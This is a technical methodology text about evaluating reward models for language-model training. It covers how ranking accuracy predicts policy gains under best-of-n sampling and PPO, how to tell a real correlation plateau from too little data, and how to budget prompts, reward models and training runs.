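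They tested the measure with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, training each combination three times with RLOO. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the Spearman correlations stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy they tried, and some were negative. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 13 reward models, but they are well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO.

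Shang and colleagues measured accuracy and policy performance on examples from the same training set, so a mismatch in prompts cannot explain the low correlations. The test responses did not come from the policies being trained, which could have been a problem, so they tested giving more weight to responses the policy was likely to produce. This did not consistently help. They conclude that reliable evaluation may require more than adjustments to ranking accuracy.

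### The same benchmark under best-of-n sampling and PPO

*RewardBench 2* scores predict performance well under one optimisation method and poorly under another, which helps separate the effect of the test set from the effect of the method. Malik and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 between the scores of 113 reward models and their best-of-16 results, averaged over seven tasks. The benchmark's 1,865 prompts were evidently enough to predict best-of-16 performance.

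The choice of policy probably contributed to the high correlation. Malik and colleagues generated the candidates with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model, after finding that with stronger models too many of the 16 candidates were correct. When most candidates are correct, a poor reward model can do nearly as well as a good one, so there is little difference in performance for accuracy to predict.

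They then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Each result is an average over nine tasks, on which the policy scored 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 result | PPO result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage and training prompts as the policy, good scores | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same lineage and training prompts, poor scores | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
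| Different lineage or training prompts | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 49.2 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

For these 17 reward models, the Spearman correlation between benchmark score and outcome is 0.79 for best-of-16 sampling and −0.04 for PPO. The Pearson correlation for PPO is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model, which scored 6.1 on the benchmark and reduced the policy's average to 38.0.

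Lineage and training prompts account for the difference between best-of-16 sampling and PPO. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy came from the Tulu line of models. Of the 17 reward models, these three gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling but were among the worst for PPO, and changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. Two others shared the policy's lineage but were trained on different prompts, and they also did worse than their benchmark scores would suggest. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks, including the original RewardBench.

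The second pattern is that PPO results level off. The nine good reward models from the policy's own lineage differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their PPO results differ by only 1.2. Random variation between training runs could produce a range that small. Reporting the best checkpoint, as Malik and colleagues did, may also have reduced the differences. A low correlation among these nine would not show that accuracy is a poor measure of reward model quality, because the nine models may all lead to equally good policies.

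The correlation between accuracy and regret can also depend on how the reward models differ from one another, even under best-of-n sampling. Wen and colleagues compared one group of reward models, built on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with another trained on increasing amounts of the same data. The correlation was much lower in the second group, possibly because its models were so similar.

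## How to tell a real plateau from too little data

If the correlation stops rising as test sets grow, it may have reached the limit of what accuracy can predict. Or the study may need something that larger test sets did not add, such as new prompts or repeated training runs. The curve looks the same in both cases, so a researcher has to show that it really is flat, then change one part of the study at a time to see which changes affect it.

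### The claim as a bound

No finite study can prove that the correlation has stopped rising altogether, because a tiny increase is always possible. The claim is testable only with a margin δ, where a plateau means that doubling the number of prompts from m to 2m raises the expected correlation by less than δ.

This bound also limits what larger test sets could add. Each doubling roughly halves the remaining distance to the limit, so all the gains beyond 2m add up to about the gain from m to 2m. If going from m to 2m adds less than 0.02, even unlimited prompts would add at most about 0.02 beyond that.

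The margin should be the smallest rise that would matter. With nine proxies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes the Spearman correlation by 0.017, so a margin of 0.02 ignores about one swap. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, suggests that researchers who can't say what size of effect would matter use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. This is too lenient for a plateau, because the smallest studies would get the widest margins.

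### Why a non-significant rise is not enough

Suppose doubling the test set raises the correlation by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.03. The rise is not significant, but the data are also compatible with a rise of 0.05. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* describes interpreting such results as "no effect" as a persistent error across the life and natural sciences. Lakens found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost always because a test was not significant.

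An equivalence test starts by assuming that the rise is at least δ, instead of assuming no rise, and the researcher can claim a plateau only by rejecting that assumption. The usual procedure tests an upper and a lower bound, but a plateau claim needs only the upper one. To keep the risk of falsely claiming a plateau at 5%, the upper end of the 90% confidence interval must lie below δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side.

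| Measured rise | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant rise? | Plateau at δ = 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.030 | −0.039 to 0.059 | No | Not shown |
| 0.002 | 0.005 | −0.006 to 0.010 | No | Yes |
| 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.003 to 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.024 to 0.056 | Yes | No |

The third row shows that a rise can be significant and still too small to matter.

The interval should come from resampling whole reward models, since the claim concerns reward models in general:

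1. Draw N reward models with replacement from the N in the study.
2. Using the same draw, calculate the correlation with m prompts and with 2m prompts, and subtract.
3. Repeat this several thousand times. The value that 95% of the differences fall below is the upper end of the 90% interval.

Using the same draw for both correlations matters because an unusual set of reward models shifts both of them together, and most of that shift cancels. What remains is mainly error in the accuracies. If the larger test set contains the smaller one, the standard error of the rise is approximately

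√((1 − r²) × v / (2mNS²)),

where r is the correlation, v the error variance per prompt that the reward models do not share, and S the standard deviation of their true accuracies. With v = 0.1, S = 3 percentage points, r = 0.75 and nine reward models, doubling from 2,733 prompts raises the expected correlation by 0.007, but the standard error is 0.03. An 80% chance of passing the test would take about 30 reward models at a margin of 0.05, and about 340 at a margin of 0.02. A study with nine or ten reward models can rarely demonstrate a plateau from a single doubling, however flat its curve looks.

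Small studies also make the equivalence test less reliable. *Improved procedures and computer programs for equivalence assessment of correlation coefficients* cites simulations in which the standard test for a single correlation missed its nominal error rate when samples were small and equivalence bounds were narrow. Bootstrapping ten reward models has problems too, so a researcher should check the error rate on simulated data of the same size.

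### Repeated draws from one pool

Random test sets from the same pool give similar results partly because they overlap, which can make a correlation seem to have converged. Two random subsets of 2,000 prompts from a pool of 2,733 have about 1,464 prompts in common, or 73% of each subset.

When m prompts are drawn from any fixed pool of M, the variance of measured accuracy between draws is proportional to 1/m − 1/M. The real error variance also includes the chance variation in which prompts ended up in the pool, and is proportional to 1/m. The table gives both as standard deviations for a reward model with 70% accuracy, one pair of responses per prompt, and a pool of 2,733 prompts.

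| Prompts in each subset | Prompts that two subsets share | Real standard error (points) | Spread between draws (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 273 | 10% | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 73% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2,733 | 100% | 0.9 | 0 |

When test sets of 2,000 prompts are drawn from the same pool of 2,733, their results vary only half as much as results on fresh prompts would. At 2,733, every draw contains the whole pool, so the results don't vary at all, even though the estimate still has sampling error.

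Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, showed how misleading this can be. They examined a method for estimating how many participants a brain-imaging study needs, in which researchers treat one large dataset as the whole population and resample from it. They simulated 1,000 people, each with 1,225 brain measures and one behavioural score, all unrelated random numbers. When they resampled 1,000 people with replacement, 63% of the correlations that had been significant by chance in the original data were significant again, compared with 5% in newly simulated people.

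The apparent gains depended on the size of the resample relative to the pool. In the study that Burns and colleagues re-examined, resampling a dataset of 3,928 people at full size gave an estimated power of 68%. Drawing 4,000 people from a different dataset of 32,572 gave an estimate of about 1%. Burns and colleagues attribute the 68% mainly to the resampling method and conclude that such studies need tens of thousands of participants rather than thousands.

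In their simulations, resamples of up to about 10% of the pool largely avoided the bias. For a pool of 2,733 prompts, that would be 273. The 10% figure comes from counting significant brain correlations, so it is only a rough guide for reward models, but it is far below the resample sizes at which a plateau would appear.

Drawing prompts with replacement also makes the correlation come out too low, because the resample adds its own sampling error to the error already in the pool. At full size, this doubles the error variance, so a resampled test of 2,733 prompts is only as reliable as a fresh test of about 1,370. Researchers should draw prompts without replacement to plot the height of the curve.

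Disjoint subsets avoid the overlap, but they allow direct comparisons only up to half the pool's size. A pool of 2,733 prompts yields ten separate sets of 273, four of 683 or two of 1,366. Voorhees and Buckley (2002), in *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error*, faced the same limit when they estimated how often a different set of search topics would reverse a comparison of two search engines. They calculated error rates directly for sets of up to 25 topics, half of their pool, and extrapolated to larger sets.

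Testing a larger sample than the existing set requires collecting new prompts of the same kinds. Before combining old and new prompts, the researcher can compare equally large sets of each, because a change in prompt type could also change the correlation.

### Growing prompts and responses separately

Once the test data are adequate, the first step is to vary the number of prompts (m) and the number of responses per prompt (k) independently. Extra responses cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of prompts, so a curve can flatten as k grows even when adding prompts would still raise it.

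The table shows an invented case in which the correlation would reach 0.75 with unlimited prompts. The reward models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of one percentage point. With two responses per prompt, the error variance that the models do not share is 0.1 per prompt, of which 0.03 comes from the prompts themselves.

| Prompts | 2 responses | 4 responses | 10 responses | 50 responses |
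|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,733 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 5,466 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 20,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

A researcher with only the first row would see a plateau at 0.71. Going from 10 responses to 50 adds less than 0.01, while doubling the prompts adds about 0.02.

Accuracy and regret should come from different prompts in this experiment, so that they do not share errors.

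### Fitting a curve with an upper limit

The next step is to estimate where the curve is heading. With k fixed, the attenuation formula gives

r(m) = L / √(1 + h/m),

where L is the upper limit and h is the number of prompts at which accuracy has a reliability of one half. Squaring and inverting turns this into a straight line: 1/r² rises in proportion to 1/m, and its value at 1/m = 0 is 1/L². Two test sizes are enough for a rough estimate,

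1/L² = 2/r(2m)² − 1/r(m)².

Correlations of 0.71 with 1,000 prompts and 0.73 with 2,000 extrapolate to a limit of 0.75. But if the measured values were 0.70 and 0.74, the limit would be 0.79, and if both were 0.72, it would be 0.72. Because errors of 0.01 in the measured correlations can move the estimated limit by as much as 0.04, the limit needs its own interval, which can be computed by resampling whole reward models and refitting the curve each time. If the interval extends to 1, the data do not show that the correlation levels off below 1.

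When both m and k vary, the same reasoning gives

r(m, k) = L / √(1 + (a + b/k + c/(k(k − 1)))/m).

The constant a represents variation between prompts, b variation between responses, and c variation between pairs.

Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, tested whether researchers predicting people's traits from brain scans should scan more people or scan each person for longer. The equivalent choice in reward model evaluation is between more prompts and more responses per prompt. With 200 people and 14-minute scans, the correlation between predicted and actual cognitive scores was 0.33. Scanning 3.5 times as many people raised it to 0.45, while making the scans about four times as long raised it only to 0.40.

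Their model has one error term that shrinks with the number of people and another that shrinks with total scanning time. With three free parameters, it explained 89% of the variation in prediction accuracy over 76 traits. A logarithmic curve did equally well for scans of up to 20 minutes but worse for longer ones. The logarithmic curve also has no ceiling, so it is unsuitable for finding a plateau and would predict correlations above 1 with enough data.

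Ooi and colleagues also improved the fit by randomising the order of each person's scans. A benchmark sorted by category needs to be shuffled too, or the curve will mix the effect of adding prompts with the effect of changing categories.

### Checking the regret measurements

The fitted limit still includes any error in regret. The researcher therefore estimates both reliabilities, using split halves of the prompts for accuracy and separate training runs for regret, and then adds runs. If the NDR from one run has reliability p, averaging s runs should multiply the plateau by

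√(s / (1 + (s − 1)p)).

In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.69, three runs should raise the plateau from 0.75 to 0.84. If it stays at 0.75, either the reliability estimate is too low or the errors are not independent between runs.

This kind of error can remain even in a very large sample. Li and Ni correlated two measures of difficulty over 50,000 training images and obtained 0.64. Correcting for variation between training seeds raised the estimate to 0.88.

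Averaging is appropriate only across interchangeable conditions. Li and Ni average over training seeds but separately analyse each setting named in a reported result. In one of their tests, a language model trailed another by 3.8 points when the prompt contained no examples and led by 16.6 points when it contained two. On average it was ahead, which hid the reversal. By the same rule, best-of-n sampling, PPO and each KL penalty need separate curves.

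### Changing the reward models and the responses

If the plateau remains after extra training runs, the next step is to add reward models, including some better or worse than the existing ones. Adding similar models narrows the interval but could raise or lower the plateau, while a wider range of quality usually raises it. The reward models in *R-Align* have accuracies in a narrow range, from 73% to 76% on HelpSteer3. Seven models spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of only about one point.

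Accuracies this close are hard to separate even with a large test. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found that small reward models trained with the same configuration but different seeds ordered 15% to 19% of response pairs differently. Changing only the seed therefore produces nearly as much disagreement as the 20% assumed in the calculations above.

The researcher then replaces the test responses with an equal number from another source. The number must stay the same because a larger set would also have less sampling error. If the correlation changes by more than it would after redrawing responses from the same source, the plateau was specific to the original responses.

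A different measure calculated from the same test can also help distinguish a real plateau from too little data. *R-Align* introduces a measure that predicted policy performance too well for the outcomes to be mostly noise, although its advantage over accuracy depends heavily on one collapsed policy.

Shang and colleagues made four separate changes to their study: measuring accuracy on *RewardBench 2* instead of the training prompts, training on a second dataset, substituting another gold reward model, and having a GPT model judge the policies. The trends were similar each time. These checks, along with three training runs per reward model, make it less likely that any one of these choices explains the low correlations, although the interval is still wide with 13 reward models.

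Researchers can sometimes demonstrate a limit without a curve by changing a reward model in a way that cannot affect its accuracy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did this for reward models that select training data. They subtracted a different constant from the scores for each prompt, which left every comparison within a prompt unchanged. The rated helpfulness of the selected responses fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Accuracy was identical before and after, so it could not have predicted the drop, however large the test set. This change would not affect best-of-n sampling, which compares responses to one prompt at a time. For reinforcement learning, the artificial reward model of Razin and colleagues, which has perfect accuracy but compressed scores, demonstrates the same kind of limit.

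### A simulated control

The last step is to run the whole analysis on simulated data in which accuracy fully determines regret. Any shortfall from a perfect correlation must then come from the study design. The normal model of reward errors provides such data:

1. For a reward model with a measured accuracy of *a*, set the correlation between its scores and the gold scores to c = sin(π(*a* − ½)).
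2. Draw standard normal gold scores for every response. Each proxy score is c times the gold score plus √(1 − c²) times independent normal noise.
3. Set the reward model's true NDR to c, and add random error of the size found between real training runs.
4. Analyse these data in the same way as the real ones, with the same pool, test sizes and number of draws.

Measurement error makes the measured accuracies slightly too spread out, so the researcher should first shrink them towards their average. The control is more realistic if c varies a little between prompts, because a constant c would make extra responses look more useful than they are.

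If the simulated curve levels off at the same height as the real one, measurement error is enough to explain the plateau. If it levels off much higher, something else is lowering the real correlation.

A second control shuffles the NDRs among the reward models, which removes any relationship with accuracy. As the test sets grow, repeated draws from one pool will still converge on a single correlation. With nine reward models, that correlation is above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in six. A flat curve with narrow intervals can therefore appear even when accuracy does not predict NDR.

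### Reading the results

| Explanation of the plateau | Change that would move the curve | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Too few prompts | New prompts, with k fixed | The correlation rises again |
| Noisy regret | More training runs, or more evaluation prompts | The plateau rises by the predicted factor |
| Too few reward models | More reward models of the same kind | The plateau may move either way, and its interval narrows |
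| Reward models too similar | A wider range of quality | The plateau rises |
| Unrepresentative responses | The same number of responses from another source | The plateau moves to a different height |
| A true limit of accuracy | None of the above, only a different measure | The plateau stays below the simulated control |

A plateau can have several causes at once. A study can establish a true limit only after trying changes that address the other possible causes and finding that the plateau persists.

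### The reported plateau

Wen and colleagues write that enlarging their test sets "does not significantly enhance correlation" and that the correlation then approaches an upper limit. They set no equivalence margin and report no equivalence test. Their data do rule out one explanation for the plateau, that the existing prompts had too few responses.

The correlations for two and five responses per prompt are enough to estimate the limit for unlimited responses. Going from two to five divides the response error by a factor between 2.5 (if it comes from single responses) and 10 (if it comes from pairs). Extrapolating 1/r² linearly to zero error gives a limit of 0.66 to 0.67 for best-of-n sampling, compared with 0.656 for five responses, and 0.67 to 0.69 for PPO, compared with 0.671. More responses from the same source could therefore add at most about 0.02 to the correlation.

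It is unclear whether 2,733 prompts were enough, because the largest test sets only added more responses to those prompts. The regret measurements also used these prompts, so new ones might lower the correlation instead of raising it.

Noisy regret cannot explain the best-of-n plateau. With the same ten reward models and the same regret measurements, the original RewardBench pairs reached 0.753, well above the limit of 0.67. Best-of-n results averaged over 2,733 prompts should also be fairly precise. If single-prompt contributions to the NDR have a standard deviation of 1, and the true NDRs have a standard deviation of only 0.05, a perfect predictor would still have a correlation of about 0.93 with the measured NDRs.

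For PPO, noise could explain the entire plateau. A perfect predictor would level off at 0.68 if the NDR's reliability were 0.46. This would require runs with the same reward model to vary slightly more than the true NDRs of different reward models do. Wen and colleagues optimised one PPO policy per reward model in the main experiment, so their data cannot rule this out.

| Explanation | Best-of-n sampling | PPO |
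|---|---|---|
| Too few responses per prompt | Excluded | Excluded |
| Too few prompts | Open | Open |
| Noisy regret | Excluded as the main cause | Open |
| Too few reward models | Open | Open |
| Reward models too similar | Open | Open |
| Unrepresentative responses | Supported as a partial cause | No clear evidence |
| A true limit of accuracy | Likely for these reward models and responses, but its height is uncertain | Open |

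The plateau is therefore real for these ten reward models and this pool of prompts, since sampling more responses would not have made accuracy a much better predictor. It does not establish a general limit on how well accuracy can predict, because another set of responses did better under best-of-n sampling and another ten reward models could plateau at a very different level.

Some of the missing evidence could come from the scores already stored, by measuring accuracy on half of the prompts and regret on the other half, and by resampling whole reward models to get an interval for the fitted limit. Another 2,733 prompts with two responses each would take 54,660 new scores from the ten reward models, less than 0.2% of the 35 million that best-of-n sampling required. Adding them would test directly whether doubling m raises the correlation.

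For PPO, two further training runs for each reward model, 20 in all, would show whether the plateau rises. If noise alone explained the plateau, averaging three runs per reward model would raise it from 0.68 to about 0.85. Determining its height for reward models in general would take dozens more reward models. Wen and colleagues had already trained two other groups for separate best-of-n experiments, so part of that work would be scoring rather than training.

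## Choosing sample sizes for a new study

A researcher planning to measure the accuracy-regret correlation has to divide a budget among prompts, responses, reward models and training runs. The best division depends on the study's purpose and the cost of each item. The example below uses published computing costs to plan one study with best-of-n sampling and another with PPO.

### Three aims that need different samples

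A developer choosing among four reward models needs to know which one leads to the best policy. This does not require estimating the correlation between accuracy and policy performance, so testing other reward models would not help. Under best-of-n sampling, the developer can often skip the accuracy test as well. If a gold reward model can judge the results, scoring 16 responses to each of 2,000 prompts measures the outcome directly and takes less than an hour of computing per reward model.

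Under PPO, the developer needs repeated runs. Suppose the best of four reward models leads each of the others by Δ in true NDR, and runs with the same reward model have a standard deviation of σ. To have a 90% chance of picking the best one, the developer needs about 6σ²/Δ² runs per reward model. If σ is 0.10, that means six runs each for a lead of 0.10, or two each for a lead of 0.20. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 between two reward models with a significance test would take about 16 runs each, but a developer who has to pick one anyway doesn't need a significant result.

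Accuracy can still help developers shortlist reward models. But Malik and colleagues advise them to copy the training recipe of the top model on a benchmark into their own workflow rather than simply use that model, because reward models from a different lineage than the policy did badly under PPO.

Estimating the accuracy-regret correlation requires many reward models, but a few thousand prompts are usually enough.

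Showing that the correlation has reached a plateau requires many reward models and also a test set that can double in size.

### Costs and the margin of error

In Malik and colleagues' experiments with models of 8 billion parameters, scoring the whole benchmark took about 8 minutes per reward model, or roughly 56,000 responses an hour. The example rounds this rate down and assumes that generating a response takes ten times as much computing time as scoring one.

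| Item | Cost in GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Scoring 50,000 responses | 1 |
| Generating 5,000 responses | 1 |
| Training one reward model for one epoch | 64 |
| One PPO run (16 GPUs for two days) | 768 |

The researcher first chooses a margin of error. Estimating a correlation near 0.75 to within about 0.1 takes roughly 100 reward models, whereas with 15 the margin is about 0.3. To test for a plateau, the researcher also chooses the smallest rise that would matter, here 0.02.

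The example assumes a gold reward model, which makes labels almost free, but human labels would change the budget. Saha and colleagues put the cost of a judgement at $5 for a person and $0.01 or less for a language model. Sorting four responses takes up to five judgements, so labelling 2,000 prompts could cost $50,000 with people and $100 with a language model. With people, that $50,000 would be better spent on 10,000 prompts with one pair of responses each.

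### The pilot

A researcher can use the pilot to estimate how much variance each source of error contributes, then project how reliable the average scores would be under other designs. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains this method, called generalizability theory, for language models that grade text.

A suitable pilot for accuracy has ten reward models, 200 prompts and four responses per prompt. For each pair of reward models, the researcher calculates the +1, 0 and −1 scores used earlier for paired comparisons. The variance and covariances of these scores give the prompt, response and pair variance components. If errors are independent between models, halving each component gives the error variance for one reward model.

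A PPO pilot that trains four reward models three times each would take 9,216 GPU-hours. The researcher can keep these runs in the final study if the settings stay the same and the researcher used the pilot only to estimate variances. Looking at the pilot's correlation before deciding whether to continue would bias the result.

The pilot has to measure the same outcome as the main study, because seeds affect some outcomes much more than others. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found large differences in accuracy between their three runs, but all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length.

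Estimates from a few reward models or runs are imprecise. In Kishore's simulated data, where three language models graded the same texts, the estimated variance in their severity was 0.077, with a 95% interval of 0.020 to 4.136. With ten reward models, an estimated standard deviation in accuracy of 3 points has an interval of 2.1 to 5.5 points. An estimated σ of 0.10 from the 12 PPO runs has an interval of 0.07 to 0.19. The researcher should therefore repeat the planning calculation with both ends of these intervals.

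Even so, a pilot can show where extra spending would help. In Messing's simulations under the default assumptions, projections from estimated variances always identified the most useful design change. For a safety benchmark, using three judges and three versions of the grading instructions cut the projected standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. A design with five versions and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only another 5%.

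### Simulating the whole table

The next step is to simulate studies of different sizes using the variances from the pilot. In this pseudocode, `noise(V)` draws a random number with mean zero and variance V, and `rho` is the assumed true correlation.

```
for each affordable design (m, k, N, s):
  repeat 2,000 times:
    for each reward model i = 1..N:
      draw true accuracy A[i] and true NDR R[i] with correlation rho
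      for each prompt j = 1..m:
        P = noise(V_prompt)
        for each response a = 1..k:  U[a] = noise(V_response)
        for each pair (a, b):
          score[i,j,a,b] = A[i] + P + U[a] + U[b] + noise(V_pair)
      E = noise(V_eval)
      for each training run t = 1..s:
        outcome[i,t] = R[i] + E + noise(sigma^2)

    average the scores and outcomes of each reward model
    r_full = correlation using all m prompts
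    r_half = correlation using a random half of the prompts
    resample reward models to get an interval for r_full
      and an upper limit for r_full - r_half
    check whether the most accurate reward model has the highest R

  report the average width of the interval, how often the upper
    limit is below 0.02, and how often accuracy picks the best model
```

For best-of-n sampling, s is 1 and `sigma` is 0. The simulated scores are continuous rather than right or wrong, which makes little difference after averaging over thousands of prompts. The program leaves out difficulty that all reward models share, and this omission does not affect the correlation. A faster version draws each reward model's average error directly.

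The researcher then doubles one sample size at a time and compares how much each change narrows the interval per GPU-hour. The calculations below use the attenuation and Fisher formulas, which should give results close to the simulation's. They assume these values:

| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| True Pearson correlation | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of true accuracy | 3 points |
| Standard deviation of true NDR | 0.15 |
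| Standard deviation between PPO runs | 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of one prompt's contribution to the NDR | 1 |
| V_prompt, V_response and V_pair | 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05 |

Assuming the same true correlation for both optimisation methods makes their costs easier to compare, but published results suggest that the correlation may be lower for PPO.

### About 100 reward models with best-of-16 sampling

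Each reward model scores four responses to each of 2,000 accuracy prompts and 16 candidates for each of another 2,000 prompts, which makes 40,000 scores per reward model. Scoring takes 80 GPU-hours for all 100 reward models. They all score the same responses, so generating those takes just another 8 GPU-hours. The study needs about 90 GPU-hours in total with public reward models, or about 6,500 if the researcher has to train them.

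The expected correlation is 0.73, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.81. Doubling the number of reward models would narrow this interval by 0.06, compared with only 0.003 for doubling the number of accuracy prompts.

The interval is too narrow if many of the reward models are related. Suppose the 100 models come from 25 families of four, and members of a family share half of their variance in both accuracy and NDR. The 100 models would then provide about as much information as 57 unrelated ones, and the interval would widen to 0.58 to 0.83. So adding a model from a new family is more useful than adding another version of a model already in the study.

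This design can also test for a plateau using little extra compute. With 6,000 accuracy prompts instead of 2,000, the researcher can compare the correlation at 3,000 and 6,000. If the planning values are right, the study has about an 80% chance of excluding a rise of 0.02 between those sizes. The additional responses and scores take about 35 GPU-hours, so finding 4,000 suitable new prompts is likely to be the harder part.

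The researcher can use the stored scores to calculate the correlation for every n up to 16. The study cannot show how well accuracy predicts PPO results, or what happens at n = 1,280, where rare errors among the highest-scoring responses matter more.

### About 15 reward models with PPO

Training policies with 15 reward models and three seeds each takes 45 runs, or 34,560 GPU-hours. Training the reward models adds 960 GPU-hours, while testing their accuracy and evaluating the policies add about 20. A single PPO run uses more than eight times as much compute as the whole best-of-16 study with public reward models.

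The 17 single PPO runs by Malik and colleagues took about 13,000 GPU-hours, almost a quarter of their project's computing. They used only reward models with the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) as the policy, because combining different tokenizers is complicated. A researcher with the same restriction may find few suitable public reward models and have to train new ones.

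The table compares ways to spend roughly 35,000 GPU-hours.

| Reward models | Runs for each | Expected correlation | 95% interval | 95% interval for σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.77 | No estimate |
| 30 | 2 for 13 models, 1 for the others | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.81 | 0.07 to 0.16 |
| 22 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.08 to 0.14 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.26 to 0.89 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.93 | 0.08 to 0.13 |

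Using each run for a different reward model gives the narrowest interval for the correlation, even though noisy outcomes lower the correlation itself. However, it is then impossible to tell how much of the correlation's shortfall from 1 is due to noise. Two runs for each of 22 reward models measure σ almost as well as three runs for each of 15, and give a narrower interval for the correlation. Three runs each make more sense if only about 15 suitable reward models exist.

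With 15 reward models and three runs each, the study has about an 83% chance of showing that the correlation is above zero, but it cannot distinguish a moderate correlation from a strong one. If σ is 0.19, the upper end of the pilot's interval, the expected correlation would fall to 0.59, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.85.

The study could reveal reward models that have good accuracy but produce bad policies. If one reward model in five behaves this way, a random sample of 15 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only one in twenty does, the chance is 54%. Repeated runs would help show whether the reward model or an unlucky seed caused the bad result.

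The study could not reliably show a plateau at a margin of 0.02. Even with 6,000 accuracy prompts, it would pass the equivalence test only about a quarter of the time.

The two designs work best together. If the researcher draws the 15 reward models from the 100 by a rule fixed in advance, the study can compare best-of-16 and PPO results for the same models. Choosing the 15 after seeing their outcomes could create or hide a difference between the methods.

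### How existing benchmarks compare

The table shows what share of its limit the correlation would reach with each test set, given the assumed error variances and two spreads of true accuracy. Frick and colleagues report a total of 18,593 prompts and 113,836 responses for Preference Proxy Evaluations. These totals combine two quite different datasets, which the table lists in separate rows.

| Test set | Prompts | Responses | Responses per prompt | Share of limit, 3-point spread | Share of limit, 1-point spread |
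|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 5,970 | 2 | 98% | 87% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human preferences | 16,038 | 32,076 | 2 | Over 99% | 97% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, correctness | 2,555 | 81,760 | 32 | 99% | 94% |
| *RewardBench 2* | 1,865 | About 7,460 | 4 | 96% | 75% |
| Example study | 2,000 | 8,000 | 4 | 99% | 90% |

The correctness data contain ten times as many responses as the example study but give only slightly better results, because they come from only 2,555 prompts. Spreading the same 81,760 responses over 20,440 prompts would raise the last figure from 94% to 99%. But Frick and colleagues needed 32 responses per prompt to simulate best-of-32 sampling. Their accuracy measure uses only five pairs per prompt.

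*RewardBench 2* is less precise than its number of prompts suggests. Malik and colleagues give its six categories equal weight, although the smallest has 102 prompts and the largest 495. If the error per prompt is the same in every category, the overall score is only as precise as a simple average over about 1,290 prompts. The table accounts for this, but it uses the spread and error per prompt of accuracy on single pairs. Both may be larger for *RewardBench 2*, where the reward model must choose the best of four responses.

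All these test sets are large enough to estimate a correlation among reward models that differ widely. When the models have a spread of only one point, a larger test set helps substantially. Even with 100 reward models, showing a plateau at a margin of 0.02 requires thousands more prompts than RewardBench or RewardBench 2 contains. The human preference data would be large enough.

### What to report

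Readers need to know which parts of a study its interval covers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give a clear recent example. They trained reward models with different objectives, using the same five seeds for each, and compared how well the models selected responses to 1,123 prompts. To calculate intervals, they used a crossed bootstrap with 2,000 repetitions:

1. Draw prompts with replacement.
2. Independently draw five seeds with replacement, and use the same prompts and seeds for every training objective.
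3. Select the responses again from the resampled data, calculate the difference in quality for each seed, and average the differences.

Because the study made two comparisons at each model size, its intervals run from the 1.25th to the 98.75th percentile instead of the usual 2.5th to 97.5th. With the larger models, including each prompt's average rating in the training objective raised the quality of the selected responses by 0.118 points, with an interval of 0.072 to 0.160.

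In a correlation study, the researcher would instead sample prompts and reward models, keeping each model's runs together to avoid counting the error between runs twice.

A crossed bootstrap still works poorly with very few seeds. It underestimates the part of the standard error that comes from seeds by about 11% with five seeds and 18% with three. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) found that resampling three seeds along with the prompts gave wider intervals than resampling prompts alone, but noted that these intervals rest on only three observed values.

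Another option is to report the error from runs and the error from evaluation questions separately. *DISCOVER* (2026) does this when testing a method for choosing training data. Using 10% of the data, the method beat random selection by 3.25 points over three runs, with an interval of 2.12 to 4.37. Using 5%, random selection did better in the original single run, but the new method did better on average over three runs.

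Intervals that account only for variation between repeated runs on the same questions can be misleading. Messing reanalysed a leaderboard for AI agents whose published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When the intervals also accounted for variation between tasks and between the programs that run the agents, they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

The table lists what a paper should report, with entries for the example PPO study.

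| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts (m) and responses per prompt (k) | 2,000 accuracy prompts with four responses each, and the source of both |
| Reward models (N) | 15, with their families, range of accuracy and the rule for choosing them |
| Training runs (s) | Three per reward model, including any that collapsed |
| Optimisation | PPO settings, and the final checkpoint of every run |
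| Split of prompts | Separate prompts for accuracy and regret, with duplicates removed across the two sets |
| Resampling | Accuracy prompts and reward models drawn independently, with each model's runs kept together |
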